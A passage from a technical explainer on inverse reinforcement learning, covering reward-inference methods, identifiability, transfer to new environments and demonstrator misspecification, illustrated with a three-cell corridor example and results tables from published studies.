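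We can run the simpler version on the woman who leaves through L on seven days out of ten. Each exit is one step from the start, so her feature expectations are (0.63, 0.27). If the first policy is "always right", with expectations (0, 0.9), subtracting these from hers gives weights of 0.63 for L and −0.63 for R. The best policy under those weights is "always left", with expectations (0.9, 0). Her expectations lie on the line between those of the two policies, so the algorithm stops. An agent that picks one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode, with a 70% chance of "always left", earns the same reward on average as she does, whatever the rewards at the exits are.

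If her three walks to R were mistakes, this agent repeats them. The designer can instead inspect the collection of policies and choose one. Abbeel and Ng prove that at least one policy in the collection will do about as well as the demonstrator or better. They selected policies this way in their driving experiment, in which one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles. The learned policies reproduced every style, including hitting as many cars as possible.

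The weights are less trustworthy than the policies. One driving style kept to the middle lane and ignored other traffic. Its fitted weights were 0.81 for the middle lane, 0.01 for collisions and −0.51 for the right lane. The near-zero weight for collisions fits a driver who doesn't care about them. But the driver had expressed no particular dislike of the right lane, so the −0.51 may be the same kind of artefact as the −0.63 at exit R.

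Abbeel and Ng also prove an upper bound on the number of demonstrations needed. With two features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 95% chance of coming within 0.1 of the demonstrator's value, the bound is about 175,000. The driving experiment needed only one recording per style, so the bound is useful mainly as proof that the number is finite and grows slowly with the number of features.

### Updating on imperfect choices

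Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method allows the demonstrator to make mistakes. It treats her as Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are more likely but not certain:

$$P(a|s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a;R)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\beta Q^*(s,b;R)}}$$

The constant $\beta$ (their $\alpha$) measures how reliably she chooses the better action. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she approaches perfection. Each observed action then updates the probability of each candidate reward by Bayes' theorem:

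$$P(R|\text{actions})\propto P(R)\prod_{i}P(a_i|s_i,R)$$

The product assumes that her policy stays the same throughout, so that her choices are independent once we know the reward.

Suppose an observer in the corridor considers tasks A and B equally likely and then watches the demonstrator step right from cell 2.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of going left from cell 2 | 3.6 | 1.46 |
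| Value of going right from cell 2 | 2.92 | 1.8 |
| Probability of going right if $\beta=1$ | 0.335 | 0.585 |
| Probability of going right if $\beta=5$ | 0.032 | 0.847 |

With $\beta=1$, the probability of task B rises from 0.5 to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.585}{0.5\times0.335+0.5\times0.585}=0.64$$

If she does the same again on another day, the observer's confidence rises to 0.75. If the observer instead keeps watching on the first day and sees her leave through R, it rises to 0.82, because going right from cell 3 is a worse mistake in task A than the step from cell 2. With $\beta=5$, the single step from cell 2 is enough to raise it to 0.96. The observer's confidence therefore depends heavily on $\beta$, which describes the demonstrator rather than the task, and a wrong value can mislead the observer.

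Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards, so the observer needs a prior over all of them. Ramachandran and Amir suggest priors concentrated near zero when most states probably don't matter, and priors with peaks at high and low values when the task has a goal. They sample from the posterior with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which takes small random steps through the space of rewards and accepts each step with a probability that depends on how plausible the new reward is compared with the old one. At each step it checks whether the current best policy is still best, and replans only if it isn't. If the prior is Laplacian and the observer knows the whole of an optimal policy, the most probable reward is the one Ng and Russell's algorithm finds.

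An agent acting on this posterior should plan for the average reward rather than the most probable one, which Ramachandran and Amir prove minimises its expected loss. After one step right with $\beta=1$, the average is 2.09 at L and 2 at R, so from cell 2 the agent should still go left, although task B is more probable. This is because it loses 1.8 by leaving through R if the task is A, but only 0.9 by leaving through L if the task is B. After the second step right, the average at L falls to 1.74, so the agent should go right.

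### Whole routes and Pittsburgh's taxis

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions. If $f_{\zeta}$ counts the features along a path $\zeta$ and the transitions are deterministic, the path has probability

$$P(\zeta|\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_{\zeta}}}{Z(\theta)}$$

where $\theta$ holds the reward weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average feature counts, this one has the highest entropy, so it favours no path more than the counts require. The fitting rule is simple, because the direction in which to adjust the weights is the demonstrator's average counts minus the model's.

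For the woman who leaves through L on seven days out of ten, we allow only the two direct paths, because if she could wander without penalty there would be infinitely many paths and $Z$ would be infinite. With both weights at zero, the model predicts that she uses each exit half the time. Her observed frequency differs from this prediction by +0.2 for L and −0.2 for R, so the algorithm raises L's weight and lowers R's until they reach 0.42 and −0.42, where the model predicts 70% and 30%. This method returns a moderate preference for L, whereas Ng and Russell's could explain her behaviour only by giving the two exits equal reward.

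Modelling paths instead of actions changes the predictions when routes branch. Suppose three equally good routes lead from one place to another. One leaves the start by its own road, and the other two share a road before they fork. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a probability of one third. The Boltzmann model of single actions gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Its probabilities also change for the return trip, where the driver reaches the forks in a different order. If the routes are not equally good, it may not give the best one the highest probability.

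Ziebart and colleagues developed their method to model taxi drivers. They recorded 25 drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. Their map had over 300,000 road segments as states and 900,000 possible turns as actions. They described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or full of loops, they fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the rest, about 1,850 trips, and tested them on the other 7,403.

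Each model had to predict the route from the start and the destination.

| Model | Distance shared with the actual route | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann choice of actions, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning fits weights that make the demonstrated route clearly better than its alternatives, which works poorly when drivers are inconsistent. The maximum-entropy and Boltzmann models are only a point or two apart, so most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, not from the choice between these models. The maximum-entropy model has a clearer advantage in the probabilities it gave the actual routes, which were about 2.9 times as high, on a geometric average, as the Boltzmann model's.

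The study also shows how a reward can carry over between tasks. Each destination is a different task, but Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers feel the same about left turns and motorways wherever they are going. One set of weights could therefore predict trips to destinations outside the training data, as long as the planner had the map.

### Learning without a world model

Ziebart and colleagues could add up the probabilities of paths because they knew the road network. A robot with many joints often has no such map. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the map with practice. Their method, AIRL, trains a classifier $D$ to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's:

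$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a|s)}$$

The agent acts for a while with its current policy $\pi$. The classifier then trains on the agent's steps and the demonstrator's by adjusting $f$. Next, the agent trains with the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which is higher for steps that look like the demonstrator's and simplifies to $f-\log\pi$. This cycle repeats until the classifier can do no better than guess.

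At that point $f$ may only describe which actions the demonstrator prefers in the original environment, and this is not much use in another one. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The $h$ terms can account for the benefit of moving to a better state, so that $g$ represents only the reward. If the transitions are deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states are suitably connected, then ideally $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant and $h$ equals the optimal value plus a constant.

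The four-legged robot that learned to crawl after losing the use of two legs was trained on a reward inferred by this method. It scored 130, compared with 316 for a robot trained on the true reward and −59 for one that kept a policy learned by imitation. The inferred reward therefore still fell well short of the true one. Making the reward depend only on the state can also lower performance when the robot and task stay the same. In Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

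The five methods use transitions in different ways and return different things.

| Method | How it uses the transitions | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell | Computes values from known probabilities | One reward |
| Abbeel and Ng | Solves a new task in every round | A collection of policies, with weights that may not be the true ones |
| Ramachandran and Amir | Computes optimal values for many candidate rewards | A probability distribution over rewards |
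| Ziebart and colleagues | Adds up paths through a known map | One set of weights and a probability for every path |
| Fu and colleagues | Acts in the environment or a simulator | One reward and a policy |

Abbeel and Ng's method can also do without known probabilities if a model-free algorithm solves the task in each round. But then the agent has to practise, which is impossible if the designer has only records, for example of doctors' decisions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) presents a method for this situation, called GenPQR. It uses a version of the Boltzmann model in which the values allow for the demonstrator's future randomness. With $\beta=1$, this gives

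$$\log\pi(a|s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

An ordinary classifier that predicts her actions therefore also estimates how much better one action is than another. To turn these differences into rewards, the method needs a fixed point, such as an action whose reward the designer already knows in every state. It can then estimate the values by regression on the recorded next states, and the Bellman equation gives the rest:

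$$r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma E[V(s')|s,a]$$

The records replace the world model, so the estimate will be poor for actions the demonstrator rarely took. The agent still needs a model, or practice, to plan with the reward.

### When copying is enough

If the agent only has to do what the demonstrator did, behaviour cloning is simpler than inferring a reward. It trains a network by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and needs neither a world model nor a reward.

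The best-known weakness of copying a demonstrator's actions is that errors compound. An agent that copies each action correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 steps without a slip. A slip can take it to a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy and is likely to slip again. Copying also needs more demonstrations if the policy is more complicated than the reward. Abbeel and Ng's grid has 16,384 cells, each of which needs an action, but its reward has only 64 weights. Their algorithm came close to the expert after a few demonstrations, while an agent that copied the expert's actions in states the expert had visited, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more.

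Some imitation methods avoid the compounding problem without inferring a reward. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a loop much like AIRL's, but its classifier has no special form and the method returns only a policy. The agent practises, so it can learn to recover from its mistakes. Fu and colleagues compared GAIL and AIRL on four standard tasks with matching training and test conditions. They found almost no difference, and each method scored higher on two tasks.

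Copying the demonstrator is probably enough if the agent will face the same goals, starting points and transitions, and if the recordings cover the situations it will meet. Copying is also easy enough to try first, as a baseline that an inferred reward should beat. Inferring the reward becomes worthwhile when the goals, starting points or transitions will change, provided the reward still applies.

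### Rewards where nobody has been

*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that inferred rewards often fail this condition. In its simplest task, a point has to move to the centre of a square, and the four demonstrations together form an X. Maximum-entropy methods gave a high reward along the X and a low one everywhere else. This reward is a reasonable way to distinguish expert behaviour from other behaviour, but it doesn't guide an agent that starts between the arms towards the centre.

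Their alternative judges a reward by the policy it produces. In an inner loop, the agent practises and updates its policy parameters $\theta$ to earn more of the current reward, whose parameters are $\psi$. An outer loop then measures how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrator's,

$$L(\psi)=E\big[(\pi_{\theta(\psi)}(s)-a)^2\big]$$

and adjusts $\psi$ to reduce the difference. It does this by differentiating through the policy update, to find how a small change in the reward would have changed what the agent learned. Since the agent explores while it practises, the reward has to guide it in places that the demonstrator never visited. In the point task, the result was a smooth bowl centred on the goal.

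The harder test used a simulated robot arm. The researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations of reaching for targets in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. They then trained new policies on the inferred rewards, with targets drawn from larger cubes.

| | 0.25 m | 0.4 m | 0.55 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL reward, new policy | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| AIRL reward, new policy | 96% | 94% | 34% |
| BC-IRL policy, no further training | 94% | 70% | 48% |
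| AIRL policy, no further training | 89% | 57% | 38% |
| Behaviour cloning | 86% | 56% | 35% |
| GAIL | 88% | 58% | 37% |

About seven-eighths of the 0.4-metre cube lies outside the original one, so AIRL's 94% there is a success for an inferred reward. In the largest cube, where 95% of the space is new, AIRL's inferred reward did no better than its old policy. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't guarantee an advantage over copying behaviour, even when the agent can practise in the new setting.

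Part of the gap arises because the rewards are hard to learn from. In the point task, all the demonstrations ended at the goal, so the X-shaped reward was also highest near the centre. When Szot and colleagues trained an agent on AIRL's reward for three times as long, it did end up close to the goal. A planner with a good world model might have found the goal sooner. The experiments are also small, with three runs for each result on the arm. Both involve reaching for a target, where a bowl-shaped reward is exactly right.

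*TW-CRL* (time-weighted contrastive reward learning, 2025) reports a test in a maze with traps. The demonstrations all had the goal in one cell, but the agents were trained and scored with goals in one cell, three cells or any cell. The new method's average return fell from 253 with one cell to 221 with any cell, while GAIL's fell from 159 to 55. The paper describes some drop for all five methods, but MERIT's return rose from 51 to 68. The variation between runs was large enough that it could explain that increase.

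A reward that extends smoothly to new states can still be wrong. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) criticises methods that choose arbitrarily among the rewards that fit, and instead uses the centroid, or average, of such a set. In a simple version for the corridor, the demonstrator always goes left and each exit's reward lies between −4 and 4. The average of all the rewards that fit is then about 2.2 at L and −1.1 at R, which is less extreme than the linear programme's 4 and −4. But if somebody locked exit L, the demonstrator would leave through R and receive her reward of 2, while an agent with either inferred reward would stay in the corridor for ever.

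## Checking how far behaviour determines the reward

A demonstrator who always goes right in the corridor could have any of infinitely many reward functions. The identifiability of a reward is how far the observed behaviour narrows down these possibilities. More recordings of the same behaviour in the same place eventually stop narrowing them down.

### Rewards that fit equally well

The simplest example is the zero reward, which fits any behaviour. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number multiplies all values by the same number, so the best action stays the same. A demonstrator's mistakes can reveal the scale of the rewards, but only if the observer already knows $\beta$, because doubling every reward affects Boltzmann-rational choices in the same way as doubling $\beta$.

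Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves the best behaviour unchanged, provided that the task never ends. The corridor task does end, so the constant can change what the agent should do. If we add 1 to every move in task A, an agent that walks back and forth forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while leaving through L from cell 1 earns 5, so the agent would never leave. Subtracting the average from an inferred reward can cause the same problem, so it should be checked for.

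The least obvious case is potential shaping. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, with zero for states where the task has ended, and define a new reward:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Along any path, the added terms have a discounted sum of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0)$$

because the bonus for entering each state cancels the charge for leaving it one step later. Only the charge for the first state remains, and the agent pays that whatever it does. So $Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$ for every action, and the best action in each state is unchanged. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this holds whatever the transitions are.

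Here is task B with the optimal value of each cell (1.62, 1.8 and 2) as its potential.

| Move | Reward in task B | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left from cell 1 (exit L) | 1 | −0.62 |
| Right from cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.34 |
| Right from cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −0.38 |
| Right from cell 3 (exit R) | 2 | 0 |

The first reward describes somebody who likes R, and the second describes somebody who dislikes going left. Both make "always right" optimal, so we can't tell them apart using any recording from this corridor.

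### The same behaviour in a longer corridor

If the observer only wants to reproduce the behaviour in the same corridor, it doesn't matter which of these rewards is right, but it does matter when the corridor changes.

Suppose the observer knows that only the exits carry reward. "Always right" is then optimal whenever R pays a non-negative amount and L pays at most 0.81 times that amount. A reward of 0 at L and 2 at R fits, and so does 1.6 at L and 2 at R. Now somebody adds a fourth cell next to R. An agent starting in cell 1 faces these choices:

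| Corridor | Pay at L | Value of leaving through L | Value of leaving through R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cells | 0 | 0 | 1.62 | Right |
| Three cells | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.62 | Right |
| Four cells | 0 | 0 | 1.458 | Right |
| Four cells | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.458 | Left |

The two rewards still agree in the other three cells. In cell 1, an agent that wrongly believes L gives a reward of 1.6 gets 0 instead of 1.458. An agent that makes the opposite mistake loses only 0.142, so it is much safer to guess that L doesn't give 1.6, even though the data fit both guesses.

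The shaped reward can also fail if the demonstrator moves by pressing two buttons and an engineer later swaps what they do. If the observer attached the reward to the buttons, the agent keeps pressing "right", which now takes it left and out through L. The reward still works if the observer attached it to pairs of cells, such as "from 1 to 2". The recordings fit both versions because, in the original corridor, each button always led from a given cell to the same neighbouring cell.

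### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which reward functions remain possible given different kinds of evidence, even with unlimited data, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They let the reward depend on where an action leads, which introduces a further ambiguity that they call S′-redistribution. Behaviour depends only on the average reward over an action's possible outcomes, so reward can move from one outcome to another if the average stays the same, and outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

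*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extended the analysis to whether the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly. An agent may need this ranking if it can't carry out the best policy. For example, if someone locks R, the agent needs to know whether leaving through L is better than staying inside.

| Evidence | What stays open | Finds the best policy in the same environment? | Ranks all policies there? |
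|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect demonstrator's policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions | Yes | Almost never |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and S′-redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes | Yes |
| Perfect comparisons of clips | The scale, and sometimes much more | Not always | Not always |

The first row assumes that a demonstrator with several equally good actions sometimes takes each of them. This rules out the zero reward for someone who always goes right, because under that reward she would be indifferent and would sometimes go left.

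Noisy demonstrations can reveal more about the reward than perfect ones, because the frequency of a mistake shows how much reward it loses. A perfect demonstrator shows that R is better than L from cell 1, but not by how much. If a demonstrator errs with a known $\beta$ and only the exits carry reward, her choice frequencies in the three cells determine both rewards exactly. This depends on the noise having the assumed form, which real people's mistakes may not have.

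In a thesis, Skalse (2025) points out that how accurate an inferred reward has to be depends on its purpose. Someone using IRL to imitate a demonstrator needs only a reward that produces the right behaviour, but someone trying to find out what the demonstrator wants needs her real preferences.

### How badly a small change can matter

When the evidence is a demonstrator's policy, the "yes" entries in the table hold only for the original environment. Skalse and Abate measure disagreement between two rewards with a distance that is 0 when the rewards rank all policies alike and at most 1. They prove that, for the standard models of a demonstrator, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 after any change to the transitions, however small. The same is true of any change to the discount factor, with trivial exceptions. By contrast, noisy comparisons of clips determine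 the reward of every possible transition. That reward stays correct under a new discount factor or new transition probabilities, unless a transition that used to be impossible can now happen.

In the corridor, for example, task B can be shaped with a potential of 1,000 in cell 2 and zero elsewhere. Every move into cell 2 then earns an extra 900, and every move out of it loses 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss comes one step later and is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. If the discount factor falls to 0.89, a trip from cell 1 to cell 2 and back earns 10, so the agent goes back and forth for ever. If it rises to 0.91, passing through cell 2 loses 10, and an agent in cell 1 leaves through L. In both cases, the best choice under the original task B is still to go right.

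A sensible algorithm would be unlikely to infer a bonus of 900 in a task where the exits give rewards of 1 and 2. The theorem is about what the data can rule out, and it is little help in predicting what a particular algorithm will return. The result about transitions also relies on letting the reward depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, S′-redistribution disappears, as Skalse and colleagues note, although some potential shaping usually remains.

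Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) make both of these restrictions in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and reach a more hopeful conclusion. They assume that rewards are bounded and depend only on state and action, and that the demonstrator chooses partly at random. They prove that a reward inferred from one environment can then transfer to sufficiently similar ones. So whether a small change is dangerous depends largely on which rewards the designer excludes beforehand.

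### Watching in two environments

Another way to narrow the set is to observe the same person in different conditions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, analyse a demonstrator who maximises her reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy, or randomness, of her choices. All the rewards that fit her policy $\pi$ have the form

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

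where $v$ can be any function of the state. The observer therefore lacks one number per state. In the corridor, if any move may carry a reward, there are six unknown rewards and only three independent choice frequencies, which leaves three numbers free.

A second environment gives a second formula of this kind, and the true reward must satisfy both. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies determine the reward up to an added constant if they come from environments with different discount factors or sufficiently different transitions. The reward must be the same in both environments, and the observer must know both policies exactly, along with $\lambda$ and the transitions. The pair of environments must also be value-distinguishing, which means that adding a constant is the only change to the reward that counts as potential shaping in both.

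That last condition can fail even in simple cases. Suppose we watch the demonstrator in the corridor with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. An experimenter can't set a person's patience, but ending each episode with a known probability at every step has much the same effect. If we add 1 to the reward for leaving through either exit, add 1.45 to each move into cell 2 and subtract 1.4 from each move out of it, her behaviour stays the same under both discount factors, so we can't detect these changes from the two sets of recordings. If she could also stand still in cell 1, we could detect them and work out every reward from the recordings, assuming she earns nothing after leaving.

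Meeting the condition isn't enough either when the data are limited. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct an example with two states, where the demonstrator earns a reward of 1 for every step she spends in one of them. Her actions have no effect on where she goes in the first environment and almost none in the second. The pair of environments meets the condition, but her choices make so little difference that the exact opposite of her reward fits her behaviour nearly as well. In a third environment, where actions do affect the next state, an agent that optimises the reversed reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible value, when the total reward can never exceed 10.

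They replace the yes-or-no test with principal angles, which measure how much two environments differ in the reward changes that leave behaviour the same. If the environments differ enough by this measure, a reward that approximately fits a demonstrator in each will transfer approximately to any transition dynamics. Cao and colleagues also warn that errors in the estimated policies can grow when the two environments are too alike. A designer should therefore choose a second environment that gives the demonstrator different decisions to make, since a slightly altered copy of the first may add almost nothing.

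### Choosing what to watch

An observer who can choose the environments can learn much faster. In the corridor, the observer can compare the two rewards by lengthening the path to R. With $n$ cells, a perfect demonstrator in cell 1 goes left when the reward at L is more than $0.9^{n-1}$ times the reward at R. In task B the ratio is 0.5, so she goes right with seven cells and left with eight, which shows that the ratio is between 0.478 and 0.531. These observations don't determine the scale of the rewards, since rewards of 10 and 20 would produce the same behaviour, but a known bonus at one exit would supply a unit of measurement.

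*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses known bonuses in this way. The person's reward in each task is the sum of a known part $R$ and a lasting part $\theta_\star$ that the agent has to infer. When the agent can design the tasks, it lets the person choose in every state between staying there and moving to a reference state whose reward is zero. If she stays, $\theta_\star(s)+R(s)$ is at least zero, and if she moves, it is at most zero. The agent then adjusts $R(s)$ and repeats, halving the range of possible values for $\theta_\star(s)$ each time. If every entry of $\theta_\star$ starts between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are, because each demonstration covers every state.

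Usually the agent has to take tasks as they come. In that case it may never identify $\theta_\star$, since the same task could repeat for ever, but it can still limit its mistakes. It keeps a set of possible values for $\theta_\star$ and acts on the one at the centre. Each time the person corrects it, it discards about half of the set. With $d$ unknown numbers and a tolerance of $\epsilon$, it makes at most

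$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

mistakes. For ten unknowns and a tolerance of 0.1, that is about 1,065, which is a lot of corrections to ask of one person. The paper also proves that the worst-case number must grow at least in proportion to $d$. Both results assume that the person acts optimally, that her lasting reward depends only on the state, and that the agent knows each task's transitions and bonus. The second also requires her to notice every mistake that costs more than $\epsilon$.

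Building arbitrary tasks is rarely possible, but an experimenter might have a choice of mazes or road layouts. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the environment $T$ where the agent's present uncertainty would cost it most:

$$T^*=\arg\max_{T}\min_{\pi}\sum_{R}P(R)\big[V^*(T,R)-V(T,R,\pi)\big]$$

The bracket is the value that policy $\pi$ loses if $R$ is the true reward, and $P(R)$ is the probability the agent currently assigns to $R$. Suppose the agent thinks the reward at L is equally likely to be 0 or 1.6, knows that the reward at R is 2, and will start in cell 1. In the three-cell corridor the expected loss is zero, because going right is best whichever reward L has. With four cells it is 0.07. It peaks at 0.39 with ten cells, so the rule selects the ten-cell corridor for the demonstration.

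Kleine Buening and colleagues combined this rule with AIRL and tested the inferred rewards in environments that the agents had not seen.

| Demonstrations used | Maze | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL, chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| AIRL, random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

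Choosing the environments with the selection rule worked clearly better than using only one. It also worked better than varying the environments at random in the maze and in Swimmer, but in the other two tasks the differences were within the reported variation. So a designer who can't use the selection rule may get much of the benefit by varying the environment at random. In Swimmer, copying the demonstrator worked better than using any of the inferred rewards.

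### Recent guarantees for transfer

The rule above came without a proof of how many demonstrations it needs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives such a proof for a related method. The method first cycles through all available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then asks for demonstrations in whichever environment would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

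Once the first phase is over, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. In an environment outside the set, loss also comes from parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour in any of the available environments. Only a better set of environments can reduce this second kind of loss, however many demonstrations are added.

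The proof requires a finite set of environments, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator whose degree of randomness the agent knows. Villin and colleagues extend it to demonstrators that the agent models imperfectly, but this introduces an additional error.

They tested the method on small random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from a training set of ten environments and was scored by its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. The environments in one training set all differed to a similar degree, while those in the other differed by uneven amounts.

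| Method | Loss × 100, even differences | Loss × 100, uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Full cycle first, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the first column, using several environments brought a large improvement, but choosing among them made little difference. Choosing helped considerably in the second column, where some environments were redundant and others revealed things that the rest did not. The bottom two rows show that a reward inferred from a single environment, the usual case for IRL, transferred worse than a copied policy, even though the true reward was the same in every environment.

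The version that skipped the first phase did best, although the proof doesn't cover it. In a separate test with 100 mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking each maze in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. These were useful because a demonstrator who couldn't reach a goal wandered at random, which showed that she had no preference among the ordinary cells. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the demonstrators were simulated, so it's unclear how much of the advantage would remain with people and robots.

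### A check before reusing a reward

A designer who already has recordings and wants to use the inferred reward somewhere new can test whether the ambiguity matters there:

1. Write down the family of rewards to consider, with limits on their size. Include costs for moves and rewards that depend on the action or the next state, unless there is a good reason to exclude them.
2. Sample many rewards that fit the recordings about equally well. A Bayesian method such as PolicyWalk does this directly. Cao and colleagues' formula also turns one fitted policy into as many rewards as needed, by drawing different functions $v$ and discarding rewards that fall outside the family.
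3. Plan with each reward in the new setting, using the new transitions and discount factor.
4. Compare the policies in the states that the agent is likely to visit. Where they differ, calculate how much each policy would lose if one of the other rewards were true.
5. If the losses are too large, look for a state where the policies disagree and get a demonstration there, then repeat the check.

If the reward at R in the corridor is fixed at 2 and the reward at L can be anything from −4 to 4, the rewards that fit "always right" are those with at most 1.62 at L. In the four-cell corridor, only the 3% or so of these with more than 1.458 at L send the agent left from cell 1. Twenty random samples would miss this disagreement more than half the time, so it's worth also searching for the fitting reward under which the planned policy loses most. For an agent that plans to go right, that reward has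 1.62 at L, and the loss is 0.162. For one that plans to go left from cell 1, it has −4 at L, and the loss is 5.458.

If the sampled policies all agree, the remaining ambiguity within the family is harmless in that setting, even if the rewards look very different. The check can't detect a reward that the family leaves out or an error in the model of how the demonstrator chooses. It also assumes that her reward stayed the same throughout the recordings and will still apply in the new setting.

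## Allowing for demonstrators who make mistakes

Every method of inferring a reward needs a rule that links the reward to behaviour, such as "the demonstrator always takes the best action" or the Boltzmann-rational model. An error in this rule is called misspecification. Researchers can't correct it by collecting more recordings or detect it by comparing several fitted rewards.

Suppose the demonstrator in the corridor faces task B and starts in cell 3, but the door at exit R is stuck, so she turns back. The observer doesn't know about the door and considers tasks A and B equally likely. With $\beta=1$, a step left from cell 3 has a probability of 0.78 in task A and 0.41 in task B, so the observer's confidence in task A rises to 0.66. If the same thing happens on five days, that confidence rises to 0.96.

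### Ways to misread a person

*Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning* (Steinhardt and Evans, 2017) describes three things an observer can get wrong about a person: the actions open to her, the information she has, and her long-term plans.

In the stuck door example, the observer is wrong about which actions are available. It assumes the demonstrator has an option she doesn't have and concludes that she dislikes it. It can also be unclear what counts as an action. If someone attacks a pilot and he hits back by reflex, the observer has to decide whether the blow is evidence about his values, and it can't determine that from a video of the cockpit.

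Mistakes caused by false or missing information are probably more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew it was closed would naturally conclude that she wanted a walk. Likewise, if someone keeps forgetting his passwords, an observer who assumes he remembers them would infer that he likes resetting them.

Even a fully informed person may plan badly. Steinhardt and Evans simulated this with Alice, who has nine days to write a paper and finishes it on the last one. Working has a reward of −1, and the reward for finishing falls slightly with each day of delay, so an optimal agent would do the work on the first day or never. One model of her behavior assumed that Alice was optimal apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finally did the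 work, its estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed all her behavior to noise. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overweight the immediate future that makes people abandon their own plans, and it never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper.

Long-term plans make rewards hard to infer because a very wrong reward can predict behaviour very well. If someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach a goal on day 100, an observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. An observer who understands the goal but makes a few small errors about how she pursues it may predict less accurately. Steinhardt and Evans accept as reasonable the objection that the details of her work would reveal the goal, but point out that models closer to the true mechanism don't always predict better. They give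 the example of language models built on grammatical trees, which had predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a plain sequence.

### Separating what people want from how they plan

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't infer a person's errors along with her reward from her actions without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy, so that her policy is $\pi=p(R)$. The observer knows $\pi$ perfectly and has to work out $p$ and $R$.

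Any reward fits $\pi$, because some planner turns that reward into $\pi$. Here are five explanations for why a woman always goes right in the corridor, and what an agent would do if it planned with each explanation's reward.

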